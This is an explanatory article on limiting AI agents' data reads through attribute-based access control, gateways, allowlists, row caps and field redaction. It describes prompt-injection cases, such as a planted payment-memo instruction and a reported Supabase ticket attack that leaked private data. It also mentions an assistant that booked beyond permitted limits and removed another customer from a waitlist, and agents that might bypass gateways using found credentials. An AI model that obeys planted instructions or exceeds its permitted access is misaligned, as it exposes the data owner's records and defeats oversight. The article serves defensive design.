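# Attribute-based access control for AI agent reads: resource allowlists, bounded query windows and deterministic field redaction

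## Why an agent's read access needs its own limits

In attribute-based access control (ABAC), software permits or refuses each request for data by checking it against written rules about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Organisations have long applied ABAC to employees and conventional programs. They now also have to deal with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and calls outside tools to carry out a task.

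An agent that works with company data usually has a credential, such as an access key, that gives it access to far more data than its task needs. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can narrow this access with rules that list the resources the agent may read, limit the time range and number of rows each query can cover, and name the fields that software must remove before the result reaches the model. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and the data, enforces these rules regardless of what the model requests.

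Two publications from 2026 specify such limits for agents in detail. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a February specification from the company Accentrust and four universities, requires the server to restrict agents to listed resources, limit the query period and remove sensitive fields. Zhu, Wang and colleagues wrote it because they think letting an agent find tools is fairly easy, but deciding what each tool may do for it is hard. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), an August paper from the data company Redpanda, describes a closely related design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which also caps the number of rows. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues defined mathematically how OBPE's rules combine, released a simplified prototype and tested it with four language models.

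### From one read to the next

Take an agent that reconciles a company's accounts, matching payments in the books against lines on bank statements. It needs transactions, so the model produces a tool call: a request to an outside system with named arguments, in this case a ledger, a start date and an end date. The program around the model sends the request with a credential attached. The accounting system checks the credential, runs the query and returns records such as this invented one:

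```json
{
  "id": "tx_1042",
  "ledger_id": "L1",
  "date": "2026-03-14",
  "amount": "1840.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "status": "unreconciled",
  "counterparty": {
    "name": "Harbour Print Ltd",
    "tax_id": "EX-4821-7730"
  },
  "memo": "Inv 7731, late fee waived, call Dana on 555-0142"
}
```

The whole record enters the model's context, along with the user's task, the developer's instructions and everything the tools have returned so far. The model chooses its next call based on all of this text. After reading "Inv 7731" in the memo, it may look for invoice 7731, as a bookkeeper would. Following such references lets agents finish a job without a person spelling out each step, but it also lets whoever wrote the memo, possibly someone outside the company, influence what the agent reads.

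### What a borrowed credential lets through

Agents commonly work under credentials created for someone or something else, such as an employee's login or a service account. A person with wide access still opens records through an interface and chooses what to carry elsewhere. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent with the same access can read every record within reach and copy the text straight into its context. In their example, an agent is assigned to summarise issues from one engineering project but uses a service credential that covers many. If it reads a second project, the backend accepts the request as valid because the credential allows it.

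Much of this excess access starts at the design stage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre wrote this guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It also warns of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to act for them.

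Prompt injection is the version of that problem specific to language models. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them. In the accounts example, the attacker only has to send the company one euro and write an instruction in the payment memo for the agent to fetch the payroll ledger.

In 2025 the security team General Analysis demonstrated an attack of this kind on Supabase, a database service, through a connector that lets AI coding assistants query a customer's database. In the team's scenario, a developer asks the assistant to list recent support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. The assistant reads the ticket, fetches private data and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see. Willison (2025) noted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the assistant held a credential that skips row-level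 security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see.

Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), disputed part of this. The company said that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way and that the connector does not itself bypass row-level security, although the one in the demonstration did run with higher privileges. But it accepted the main point. It already offered a read-only mode that blocks every write, and it still ranked prompt injection as the first concern in that mode, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction can disclose anything it can read. If the assistant had been able to read only the ticket table, the planted text could have exposed far less data.

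Agents also overreach when no attacker is involved. Zhu and colleagues call them "probabilistic callers" because they may pick the wrong tool, use the right tool with the wrong arguments, or retry unexpectedly. An accounts agent that omits a start date could retrieve the company's entire history. Agents can also reach a goal by a route the user never approved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. Those actions were writes, but an agent looking for a missing payment has much the same reason to search ledgers that nobody mentioned.

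Security specialists disagree about how far to narrow an agent's access. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute that an agent should not be able to retrieve a record its user cannot open in the normal application. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, argues for a stricter limit. He says agents deserve less trust than the people they work for and should not inherit all of a user's access. Immuta has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the accounts example, because a finance director may be entitled to see payroll even though reconciling supplier payments doesn't require it.

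The government agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Supabase tells developers never to connect agents directly to production data. Anyone who can follow that advice probably should, and will have less need of the controls described here. Organisations that use an agent for reconciliation cannot follow it, because the agent has to see the real payments.

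### Attributes, roles and scopes

The usual reference for ABAC is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). It defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object by testing the attributes of the subject and object, along with environment conditions, against a policy. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = finance". The subject can be a person or software, such as an agent, acting on behalf of a person or organisation.

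| Kind of attribute | What it describes | In the accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The requester | The agent's identity and purpose |
| Object | The resource | The ledger a transaction belongs to |
| Action | The operation | Read |
| Environment | The circumstances | The time of the request, the network it comes from |

Sources differ slightly on the terminology in the third row. Hu and colleagues treat operations as a fixed set of values without attributes, while the policy language XACML, which they cite as consistent with ABAC, has attributes for all four. Either way, a rule has to match the operation. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) write a rule as conditions on the subject, object and environment, plus the operations it covers. A request succeeds if it satisfies every condition of at least one rule, and fails otherwise.

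Both OpenPort and OBPE require deny by default, which means an agent can read only what the rules allow. This suits agents because nobody can list in advance every call a model might attempt. If the company opens a new ledger, the agent cannot read it until someone adds it to the rules, whereas if access were allowed by default, someone would have to remember to block it.

Older methods base access decisions on less information. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each requester a role, such as "analyst", and each role a set of privileges. Hu and colleagues observe that a role is just one attribute. Policies that depend on several facts at once force administrators to create more and more narrow roles, a problem called "role explosion". A company with 40 ledgers, three permitted query lengths and four sets of visible fields would need 480 roles to cover every combination,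 and more if any agent needed two ledgers together.

Scopes are coarser still, because a scope is a fixed label on a credential that permits a kind of operation, such as `transaction.read`. In the accounting system, that scope lets the agent use the transaction tool but does not on its own limit which ledgers or dates it can read. Zhu and colleagues therefore check scopes first and add ABAC-style constraints for what scopes cannot express. Newer extensions to OAuth, the common standard for delegating access, can put more detailed limits in the credential itself. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that this helps if the service issuing the credential knows the agent's assignment and every backend can enforce the limits. Often one of those conditions is not met, and access then has to be restricted somewhere between the agent and the data.

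In an ABAC system, the policy decision point evaluates the rules, the policy enforcement point carries out the result, and a policy information point supplies the attributes. People write and test the rules at a policy administration point. For an agent, the gateway is the enforcement point, and it may contain the decision point or query a separate one. The gateway needs a new decision for every call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only once at start-up, an attacker can keep using an "allow" that is no longer valid.

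Somebody has to write these precise rules and keep them correct, work that More and Sural describe as complex, costly and error-prone. They asked the language models Gemini and ChatGPT to infer a policy from a table of permitted and refused accesses. The models managed this for small systems, but as the number of subjects and objects grew, they made more mistakes and produced longer policies than necessary.

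### Why a rule in the prompt is not an access control

An agent's instructions can't guarantee its read limits, although writing "read only ledgers L1 and L2, and ignore tax numbers" there would take much less work than enforcing the limits elsewhere. The model receives those instructions as text, in the same context as the memo fields. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this to an older weakness in databases, in which an attacker typed commands into a form and the database ran them. Parameterised queries fixed that weakness by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats supplied data as a command. A language model provides no basis for such a guarantee, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. David C doubts that a complete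 fix will ever come and recommends deterministic safeguards, outside the model, that constrain what the system can do.

Prompt rules have some effect. Supabase wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. In tests by Millstone and colleagues, six data-handling rules in the prompt made agents much less likely to repeat a protected value in their final answer. However, the share of trials in which protected data entered the model context fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. An agent that leaves a tax number out of its answer has still read it and can pass it on in a later tool call.

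There is also a simpler objection to relying on the prompt, which would apply even to a perfectly obedient model. As Rittenhouse and Johnson put it, "The model is never the control." The accounting system never sees the prompt and still honours the full credential, so anyone who steals the key or carelessly edits the prompt has all the old access back.

### A policy for the accounts agent

For the reconciliation job, suppose the company settles on the following. The agent may read ledgers L1 and L2. One call may cover at most 31 days and return at most 100 rows, and the agent never receives a counterparty's tax number or the memo. As a JSON object, with key names made up for the purpose, the policy looks like this:

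```json
{
  "policy_version": "2026-03-01",
  "agent": "reconciler",
  "scope": "transaction.read",
  "allowed_ledgers": ["L1", "L2"],
  "max_window_days": 31,
  "max_rows": 100,
  "redact_fields": ["counterparty.tax_id", "memo"]
}
```

The `allowed_ledgers` line is a resource allowlist, the set of resources the agent may read, with everything else refused. The next two lines limit the query window, which is the period between a query's start and end dates, and set a row cap, the largest number of records one call may return. The last line lists the values to redact, or withhold, by their field paths, which are their locations in the record. The tax number is on the list because matching payments does not require it. The memo is on the list because it can contain private details, such as Dana's telephone number, and because an outsider could plant instructions in it. Redacting the memo also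 removes the invoice number in the sample record, which would have helped with the matching.

Textbook ABAC either permits or denies a request. `max_rows` and `redact_fields` also make it possible to permit a read but reduce what it returns.

In OBPE, two parties can write such rules. The data owner, here perhaps the finance department, writes an owner policy that sets the maximum access anyone can get through the gateway. The agent's builder can add an agent policy, which can only narrow that maximum. If the finance department permits L1, L2 and L3, the builder's policy can drop L3 for the reconciler but cannot add the payroll ledger.

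## How one read request is checked

Suppose the accounts agent starts on March's payments, and the model produces this tool call:

```json
{
  "tool": "list_transactions",
  "arguments": {
    "ledger_id": "L1",
    "start_date": "2026-03-01",
    "end_date": "2026-03-31",
    "status": "unreconciled",
    "limit": 500
  }
}
```

OpenPort has more detail on how a gateway decides whether to allow a read request, and OBPE has more on how the gateway then narrows the query and trims the answer.

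### OpenPort's checks, in order

Zhu and colleagues have the gateway run six checks in a fixed order and write an audit record at the end. For the call above, the checks are these:

| Check | Question about this call | Reason code on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Is the key genuine, current and unrevoked? | `agent.token_invalid` or `agent.token_expired` |
| Network | Does the call come from a permitted address? | `agent.policy_denied` |
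| Rate limit | Has this key made too many calls in the last minute? | `agent.rate_limited` |
| Scope | Does the key carry `transaction.read`? | `agent.scope_denied` |
| Policy | Is L1 on the allowlist, and is the period short enough? | `agent.policy_denied` |
| Tenant boundary | Does L1 belong to this company? | probably `agent.forbidden` |

The specification lists `agent.forbidden` without saying which check it belongs to, but it most likely belongs to the tenant boundary check. A tenant is one of several organisations that share a system. The gateway must independently look up which tenant owns L1, for instance by fetching the ledger's metadata, because an agent can put any tenant's identifier in its arguments.

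The call goes ahead only if it passes every check:

```
Allow(r) = Authenticated(r) ∧ NetworkOK(r) ∧ RateOK(r)
           ∧ ScopeOK(r) ∧ PolicyOK(r) ∧ BoundaryOK(r)
```

Here *r* is the request, including its credential, tool name, arguments, network address and time, and ∧ means "and". If the agent had asked for the payroll ledger, the request would have passed five of the checks, because payroll belongs to the same company, but the policy check would have stopped it.

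With every refusal the gateway returns a reason code, a stable label that a program can read. If p₁ to p₆ are the checks in order, the first one to fail fixes the code:

```
i* = min { i : pᵢ(r) = false }
reason code = Code(pᵢ*)
```

Suppose an administrator issues a key without `transaction.read`, and the agent uses it to request payroll data. The request would fail both the scope check and the policy check. The scope check comes first, so the error code is `agent.scope_denied`.

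The order of the checks does not affect whether the gateway refuses a request, because a request must pass all of them. It only determines which error code the gateway returns. Because the order is published, an outside tester can send the payroll request above, expect `agent.scope_denied`, and report a fault if anything else comes back. If a developer accidentally deleted the scope check, the policy check would still refuse the request, so a test that looked only for a refusal would pass. A test that also checked the error code would catch the mistake, because the gateway would return a different one.

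Programs that run agents can also use the codes to choose their next step, provided the codes are predictable. A program that receives `agent.rate_limited` should wait and retry. If it receives `agent.policy_denied`, it should show the problem to a person, because the same request will keep failing. If it receives `agent.scope_denied`, it should reload the tool list and request more scopes only with explicit approval.

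The scheme gives a network failure and a policy failure the same code, which makes it less precise than it looks. Testing also lags behind the specification. Version 0.1.0 of the reference implementation had automated tests for only three codes, one of which concerns writes. Its tests covered the rate limiter as a component but did not check the refusal a caller would receive.

The audit record comes last and covers both refused and successful requests. For a read, it contains the outcome, the reason code, the identifiers of the key and the agent, and the paths of any redacted fields, but not their values. Zhu and colleagues allow one exception. If the gateway cannot match a credential to any registered agent, it may count the failure instead of recording it, because otherwise anyone could flood the log with junk requests.

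### From a permitted call to a trimmed answer

In OBPE, the gateway works out a "policy plan" for each call, which covers the decision, the query to send and the treatment of the response. A connector, a component written for one particular backend, first translates the call into the terms the rules use: the agent, the action, the resource, the arguments and the fields. The call then goes through these stages:

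```
call → gate → narrowed query → backend
     → row filter → field removal → masking → clean-up → agent
```

The gate permits, defers or denies each call. Every call starts as denied, and only a matching rule in the owner policy can make it eligible. After that, either the owner policy or the agent policy can make the result more restrictive. When the gate defers a call, it holds the call and sends nothing to the backend until someone decides through a channel the agent cannot reach. If nobody decides in time, the gate denies the call. A finance department might defer any read of a ledger involved in a lawsuit. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released can hold a call but cannot resume one.

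When the gate permits a call, the gateway adds the policy's conditions to the query and lowers the row limit if necessary before sending it. It enforces the limit again on the response, in case the backend didn't apply it. It then drops rows the agent isn't allowed to read, removes fields, masks values, and finally cleans the wrapper around the records, which can hold counts, error messages and markers for the next page.

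The gateway has to filter rows before it redacts fields because a row rule may depend on a field that the agent never receives. Suppose the finance department wants to withhold payments to private individuals, and only the tax number distinguishes individuals from companies. If the gateway removed tax numbers first, it could not tell which payments to withhold.

### Combining the owner's limits with the agent's

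The finance department's owner policy and the builder's agent policy both apply to the reconciler. OBPE combines them by joining their conditions with "and", taking the lowest row cap, and keeping only the fields on both lists.

Suppose the model sends a request for every unreconciled transaction in March, with a limit of 500 rows and no ledger specified. L1 has 140 of these transactions, L2 has 90, L3 has 60 and payroll has 200. Each record has the same nine field paths as the sample record.

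| | The call | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgers | Any | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2 | L1, L2 |
| Matching rows | 490 | 290 | 230 | 230 |
| Row cap | 500 | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields kept | No preference | All but `counterparty.tax_id` (8) | All but `memo` (8) | 7 |

The agent therefore receives 100 of the 230 matching rows, with seven fields in each. The builder's policy would have kept the tax number, but the owner's policy removes it, and a field is returned only if it is on both lists. Without an agent policy, the same call would have returned 250 of 290 rows, with eight fields in each.

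None of these operations can produce more than it started with. A joined condition matches at most the rows that each part matches, the lowest cap is no higher than any of the caps, and the fields common to two lists all appear on each list. If somebody adds a further cap of 60, the agent gets 60 rows. If somebody adds a cap of 1,000, perhaps thinking it will raise the limit, the agent still gets 100. Millstone and colleagues write the general case as follows, where *D* is the set of restrictions at one stage, *M* their combined effect, *x* a new restriction, and ≤ means "allows no more than":

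```
M(D ∪ {x}) = M(D) ∧ x ≤ M(D)
```

Two other results can be proved from the same operations. The order in which the software reads the rules doesn't affect the plan, because "and", "lowest" and "common to both" give the same result in any order. A plan made with an agent policy also never allows more than the owner policy would alone, because the agent policy can affect the plan only through these operations, none of which can widen it. The backend credential sets a further limit. If it cannot read L2, the agent cannot read L2 even when a policy permits it.

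Masks that show part of a value don't fit this pattern. A mask that shows the first four characters is neither stricter nor looser than one that shows the last four, because they reveal different parts of the value. OBPE applies these masks in a fixed order, so the output is repeatable, but the proof that restrictions only narrow access doesn't cover it.

The proof concerns what the plan allows, so tightening the policy can still add new rows to a particular page. Suppose the cap is 100 rows under both policies, and 20 of the first 100 rows come from L3. When the builder drops L3, the next 20 rows from L1 and L2 fill the page. The model now receives 20 records that it did not receive before the tightening, although the old rules would have let it fetch them too.

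### Why a new permit rule is different

The result about restrictions doesn't cover adding a permit rule to an existing policy, because permit rules in the same policy combine with "or". OBPE's prototype uses Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

If the agent policy's only rule about rows permits those from L1, adding a rule that permits rows from L2 increases the example agent's matching rows from 140 to 230. A proof about restrictions could not apply to this change, because the new rule grants access.

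The owner policy still limits the damage from a mistake in the agent policy. If the builder adds a rule that permits payroll rows, the agent still can't read them, because the gateway returns a row only if both policies permit it. A mistake in the owner policy can do more damage. If the finance department permits payroll rows by accident, the reconciler's own policy still keeps them out, but for an agent with no policy of its own, only the backend credential could block the read. An organisation with little time for reviewing rules should probably spend it on the owner policy.

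In the prototype, a permit rule can also carry a list of fields to keep or a row cap. When several permit rules match, the gateway applies the strictest combination of their settings. This can mislead policy writers, because a second permit rule about rows gives the agent more rows, but one with a shorter field list gives it fewer fields.

### Joining conditions correctly

Joining two conditions with "and" sounds trivial, but it goes wrong easily when the caller's own query contains an "or". Suppose the agent asks for transactions that are unreconciled or above €1,000, and the gateway simply adds the ledger rule to the end:

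```sql
status = 'unreconciled' OR amount > 1000 AND ledger_id IN ('L1', 'L2')
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this query returns every unreconciled transaction in every ledger, including payroll. Putting brackets around the agent's part of the query fixes this. OBPE requires a connector to refuse any query it cannot join reliably.

Millstone and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiment. In 116 trials, the simulated backend incorrectly evaluated the query that the gateway had built by joining the agent's conditions with the policy's. The filter became too broad in 65 of these trials, and in the rest the results lost their order, which can change which rows fit under a row cap. The rules and response filtering worked as designed, and excluding the affected trials hardly changed the main result. But a backend can still run a correct plan incorrectly, which is one reason to filter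 the rows again before returning them.

### The agent cannot choose who it is

OBPE selects an agent policy by the agent's identity. If the reconciler could pass as an agent with no policy, it would get the owner's maximum access and regain L3 and the memo field. The proofs therefore depend on the assumption that the platform running the agent attaches the identity to each call, outside the arguments that the model writes, so adding `"agent": "finance_director"` to those arguments should have no effect.

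*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides this work differently. It describes attribute-based checks that developers can add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. The added code sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call with a central server and enforces the server's decision. The agent's side also supplies the identity, role and trust level that the server uses. This approach is easy to install and can cover tools that run inside the agent's own program, whose calls would never reach a network gateway. But because the checks depend on that program, an attacker who takes control of it, or an agent that can edit its own code, could report a different role or skip the check altogether.

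### Every call has to pass the gateway

Every read must go through the gateway's check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. OpenPort assumes the agent cannot reach the databases directly, and OBPE keeps the backend credential on the gateway's side. A company has to ensure both. If a database password sits in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs, the agent may find it and bypass the gateway, and the policy then covers only the calls the agent sends through the gateway.

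An overlooked entry point has the same effect. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14537* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. In versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, administrators could require a permission scope for a tool, but an older web interface, when switched on, accepted calls to the same tool without a login. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on one severity scale and 8.1 on a newer one.

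Besides calling tools, a program can use MCP to fetch resources and prompt templates, but OBPE's prototype covers neither. It also handles only complete responses, so an operator would need separate controls for streamed data.

### A hidden tool can still be called

An agent usually starts by asking the server which tools it offers. It seems natural to control access at that point, by leaving out the tools an agent may not use. OpenPort requires the server to do this, and defines the list for agent *a* like this:

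```
VisibleTools(a) = { t : RequiredScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) ∧ PolicyAllows(a, t) }
```

A tool appears in the agent's list only if the agent holds every scope the tool requires and no policy excludes it. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, *Tools* (2026), also allows a server to vary the list according to the caller's authorisation. Redpanda's production version of OBPE also leaves forbidden arguments and removed fields out of each tool's description. This reduces wasted calls for tools and data the agent cannot access, and avoids advertising sensitive capabilities.

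Leaving a tool off the list doesn't stop an agent from calling it, because the call arrives separately. An agent may get the tool's name from public documentation in the model's training data, an older copy of the list, or instructions that an attacker planted in a memo. If the server doesn't check the call itself, the agent can use the tool just by knowing its name.

The developers of `mcp-server-kubernetes`, which lets agents manage clusters of servers, made this mistake. Three of its settings were supposed to limit which operations an agent could use, for example to read-only ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the settings changed the list of tools but had no effect on calls, so anyone who knew a tool's name could use it. The entry calls the control "effectively cosmetic". GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), dated 21 May, gives the same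 account and lists version 3.6.0 as the fix.

A tool list is also too coarse for most of the limits in the accounts example. The reconciler needs `list_transactions`, so the tool has to be on its list. But whether a call is acceptable depends on the ledger and dates, which the model specifies only when it makes the call.

### The gateway needs a description of the data

To remove `counterparty.tax_id`, a gateway needs a description of where that field appears in responses. An MCP tool can provide this in an output schema, which formally describes the structure of the tool's results. MCP has supported output schemas since a mid-2025 revision, but they are optional.

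Most developers do not declare output schemas for their tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers and found that only 234, about 13%, declared one. Millstone and colleagues cite this count to explain why a company cannot rely on a policy gateway to recognise fields when it is placed in front of an existing server.

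The share of tools with output schemas is probably not exactly 13% across all MCP servers, because Shi and colleagues chose projects by their popularity on GitHub and excluded those that generate tool definitions while running. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and tested a random sample of 400 that run locally. Afsar gives no figure for output schemas, but both papers counted annotations, optional labels that can, for example, mark a tool as read-only or destructive. About 41% of the tools in Afsar's sample had them, against 18% in the popular projects. Because the samples differ so much on one optional field, the 13% is best read as describing only Shi and colleagues' 100 servers. The share would have to be far higher before a gateway could count on finding a schema.

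Where no schema exists, someone has to write one, in the server or in software placed in front of it, and keep it consistent with what the server returns. Millstone and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for the issue tracker Jira and the service-desk system ServiceNow. If a schema omits an operation or field that matters to the policy, they advise denying access to it or controlling it some other way.

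Even a declared schema doesn't cover everything in a response. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool returning structured data also return the same data as plain text, so that older programs can read it. A gateway that removes the tax number from the structured copy must also remove it from the text copy, or the model will still receive it.

### Enforcing limits in the data store instead

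A company could put the same limits in the data store (the database or application that holds the records). Row-level security, for example, applies even to queries that bypass the gateway. It also keeps rows that a query isn't allowed to return from leaving the store.

The weakness of this approach is that the store usually authorizes a request by its credential. If the reconciler and a payroll agent share a service account, the database cannot give them different access. If that account is exempt from row-level security, as in the Supabase demonstration, the rules don't apply. Separate, narrower credentials would remove much of this problem, but they are easier to set up for one database that the company runs than for a dozen outside services.

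A gateway can apply one policy to all the services behind it, distinguish between agents that share an account, and remove fields that a service always returns. It cannot check requests that bypass it, and a mistake in its description of the data can let agents read what the policy should block. When a backend cannot narrow a query, the gateway has to fetch the forbidden rows before dropping them, so sensitive records pass through one more system that needs protecting.

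Restricting what the store returns works well with filtering the response at the gateway. In an example from Millstone and colleagues, the gateway adds a team condition to the query, so that other teams' records stay in the store, and then applies the same condition to the response. For the accounts agent, the finance department could create a database account that reads only L1, L2 and L3, while the gateway drops L3, caps the rows and removes fields. A fault in the gateway would then expose the supplier ledgers but not payroll.

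Neither place is well suited to judging a series of calls. Reading ledger L1 and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does both can send the ledger to a stranger. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a system that records the agent's calls and the flow of data between them as a graph. Its rules can block a call because of the path that led to it. OBPE's design includes a gate that would count earlier events, but the prototype doesn't include it, so it checks each read on its own.

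## Limiting which resources an agent can read

The policy for the accounts agent names two ledgers, L1 and L2. A resource allowlist can also identify permitted ledgers by their place in a hierarchy or by an attribute, such as the team that owns them. These forms may permit the same ledgers at first, but they differ in how they treat ledgers the company opens later.

### Three ways to write an allowlist

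Suppose the company opens a ledger called L4 in a folder named Suppliers, which already holds L1 and L2.

| Form | Example rule | When the agent can read L4 | Who can widen the agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit identifiers | Ledger is L1 or L2 | After someone adds L4 to the policy | People who edit the policy |
| Place in a hierarchy | Anything under Suppliers | Immediately | Also people who can put ledgers in the folder |
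| Condition on attributes | Team is payables | Once L4 has that label | Also people who can set the label |

An explicit list is the easiest to review, because it shows exactly what the agent can reach. It suits the accounts agent, which needs only two ledgers, but would be impractical for an agent that answers support tickets, since customers may open hundreds a day, too many to approve individually.

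With the other two forms, ordinary office work can change what an agent can read. In an example policy from Millstone and colleagues, a team lead's agent can read an issue if it belongs to one of the lead's projects or if its assignee reports to the lead. If a colleague reassigns an issue in another project to someone who reports to the lead, the agent can then read it, even though nobody has changed the policy.

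The wording of an attribute rule also determines whether an agent can read a resource that nobody has labelled. A rule that requires "team = payables" blocks an unlabelled ledger, while a rule that only excludes ledgers marked confidential could allow the agent to read it.

Labelling thousands of documents is tedious, so companies may want a language model to do it. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested this with 105 synthetic documents from a fictional clinic. They built a gate that uses a document's label, the reader's role and the patients assigned to that reader to decide whether the reader may see the document. With labels written by people, the gate followed the intended policy for all 2,520 combinations of reader and document. With labels written by language models, it did worse in all seven configurations tested. The models identified a document's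 sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% of documents.

Some of that is unsurprising, because a clinic chooses who may read its billing records, and the text of a record may not show that choice. But the models were also inconsistent: when Thornton and colleagues had them label the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. A person should therefore set, or at least approve, any label that controls access.

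The clinic example also shows why one attribute may not be enough. In 367 of the 2,520 combinations, the reader had a permitted role but no assignment to the patient or employee the document was about. A gate that checked only roles would have allowed all 367.

### Permissions arranged as a tree

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access-control framework for agents in which each permission names a place in a tree and an action. For a calendar, the levels of the tree are year, month and day. This permission lets an agent read every day in June 2026:

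```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January.

Each application supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. In a demonstration, an agent with the permission above could check availability in June, but AC4A blocked its call for July because the June permission covered none of what that call needed. AC4A also blocked the agent from adding an event on 29 June, because the agent had permission only to read.

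For a request for events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, the application's function can list the 46 days individually or round up to two whole months. If the user has granted access to January and the first half of February, listing the days lets the call through, while rounding up blocks it. Mistakenly reporting only January would be much worse, because an agent with permission only for January could then read the first half of February. AC4A cannot detect this mistake.

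According to Sharma and Grossman, the framework's biggest practical limitation is that developers have to write and maintain these functions. Their evidence is two case studies in which they deliberately triggered the forbidden requests. The studies show that the checks work when the functions are correct, but they don't measure how often developers would get the functions wrong.

A permission for a parent always covers its children, including any that developers add later. If a calendar application starts storing working hours under each day, an agent that can read the day can read the working hours too. This keeps old permissions working, which Sharma and Grossman count as an advantage, but someone who agreed to share appointments may now be sharing more than they expected.

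AC4A can also hide parts of a web page from an agent that uses a browser. A configuration file links parts of the page to permissions, and anything missing from the file stays visible. This is practical because most of a page is headings and menus, but it means access is no longer denied by default. If the site adds a panel of private data, the agent may be able to read it until someone updates the file.

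### Before the query or after it

A gateway can enforce an allowlist by adding a condition to the query, so the data store returns only permitted rows. It can instead send the query unchanged and remove forbidden rows from the response.

In the March example, the company has 490 unreconciled transactions, of which 230 are in L1 and L2. If the gateway adds the ledger condition to the query, at most 230 rows leave the store. If it filters the response instead, all 490 leave, including 200 from payroll, and the gateway discards 260. The agent receives the same records either way, but filtering the response sends payroll data across the network and into the gateway's memory, where a debugging log could capture it.

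Filtering afterwards also wastes work and interferes with row limits. Suppose the store returns the first 100 of the 490 rows, with the ledgers evenly mixed. Only about 47 would pass the filter, so the gateway would have to fetch more pages or return fewer than 100 rows to the agent.

Filtering afterwards works with almost any backend, as long as the response contains the information the rule needs. Some services cannot search by team or project, and others cannot evaluate a rule that depends on outside information, such as who reports to whom. Where the backend supports the condition, the gateway should use both methods.

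Search rankings can reveal information about documents an agent isn't allowed to read. If a search engine ranks every document before the system checks permissions, an agent whose first visible result is number four could conclude that three forbidden documents matched its query better. Thornton and colleagues propose finding the identifiers of possible matches first, checking permission for each, and only then fetching any text. Their experiment tested the permission decisions but not this search procedure.

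### From query modification to row-level security

Databases have added access conditions to queries since the 1970s. Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described the method for INGRES, a database they were building at Berkeley. In their example, an employee called Smith may see only his own record but asks for Jones's salary. The system changes the condition in his query from the first line below to the second:

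```
name = Jones
name = Jones AND name = Smith
```

No record meets both conditions, so Smith gets nothing.

In general, the system looks for permissions that cover every column the query mentions. If *Q* is the user's condition and *Q*₁ to *Q*ⱼ are the conditions attached to those permissions, the system runs the query with this condition instead:

```
Q ∧ (Q₁ ∨ Q₂ ∨ … ∨ Qⱼ)
```

Here ∨ means "or", so the user gets rows that match the original query and at least one permission. Because permissions depend on columns, an administrator can let a user list every salary but not the names that go with them.

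Stonebraker and Wong expected the overhead to be negligible in most cases. The added condition might speed up a query by letting the database use an index. They expected queries to be slower when a permission contained an "or" condition or required a lookup in another table.

Rewriting a query to add an access restriction can make the answer misleading. In Stonebraker and Wong's sample table of six employees, a user called Adams may see salaries only in the toy department. If Adams asks for the company's average salary and the system adds this restriction, the answer is 12,500 instead of the true average of 18,500. An agent could easily report the lower figure as the company average. Stonebraker and Wong let administrators choose, for each function such as an average or a count, whether to apply the restriction or allow unrestricted figures for the whole table. The system could also warn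 the caller that rows are missing, but this would reveal that hidden rows exist.

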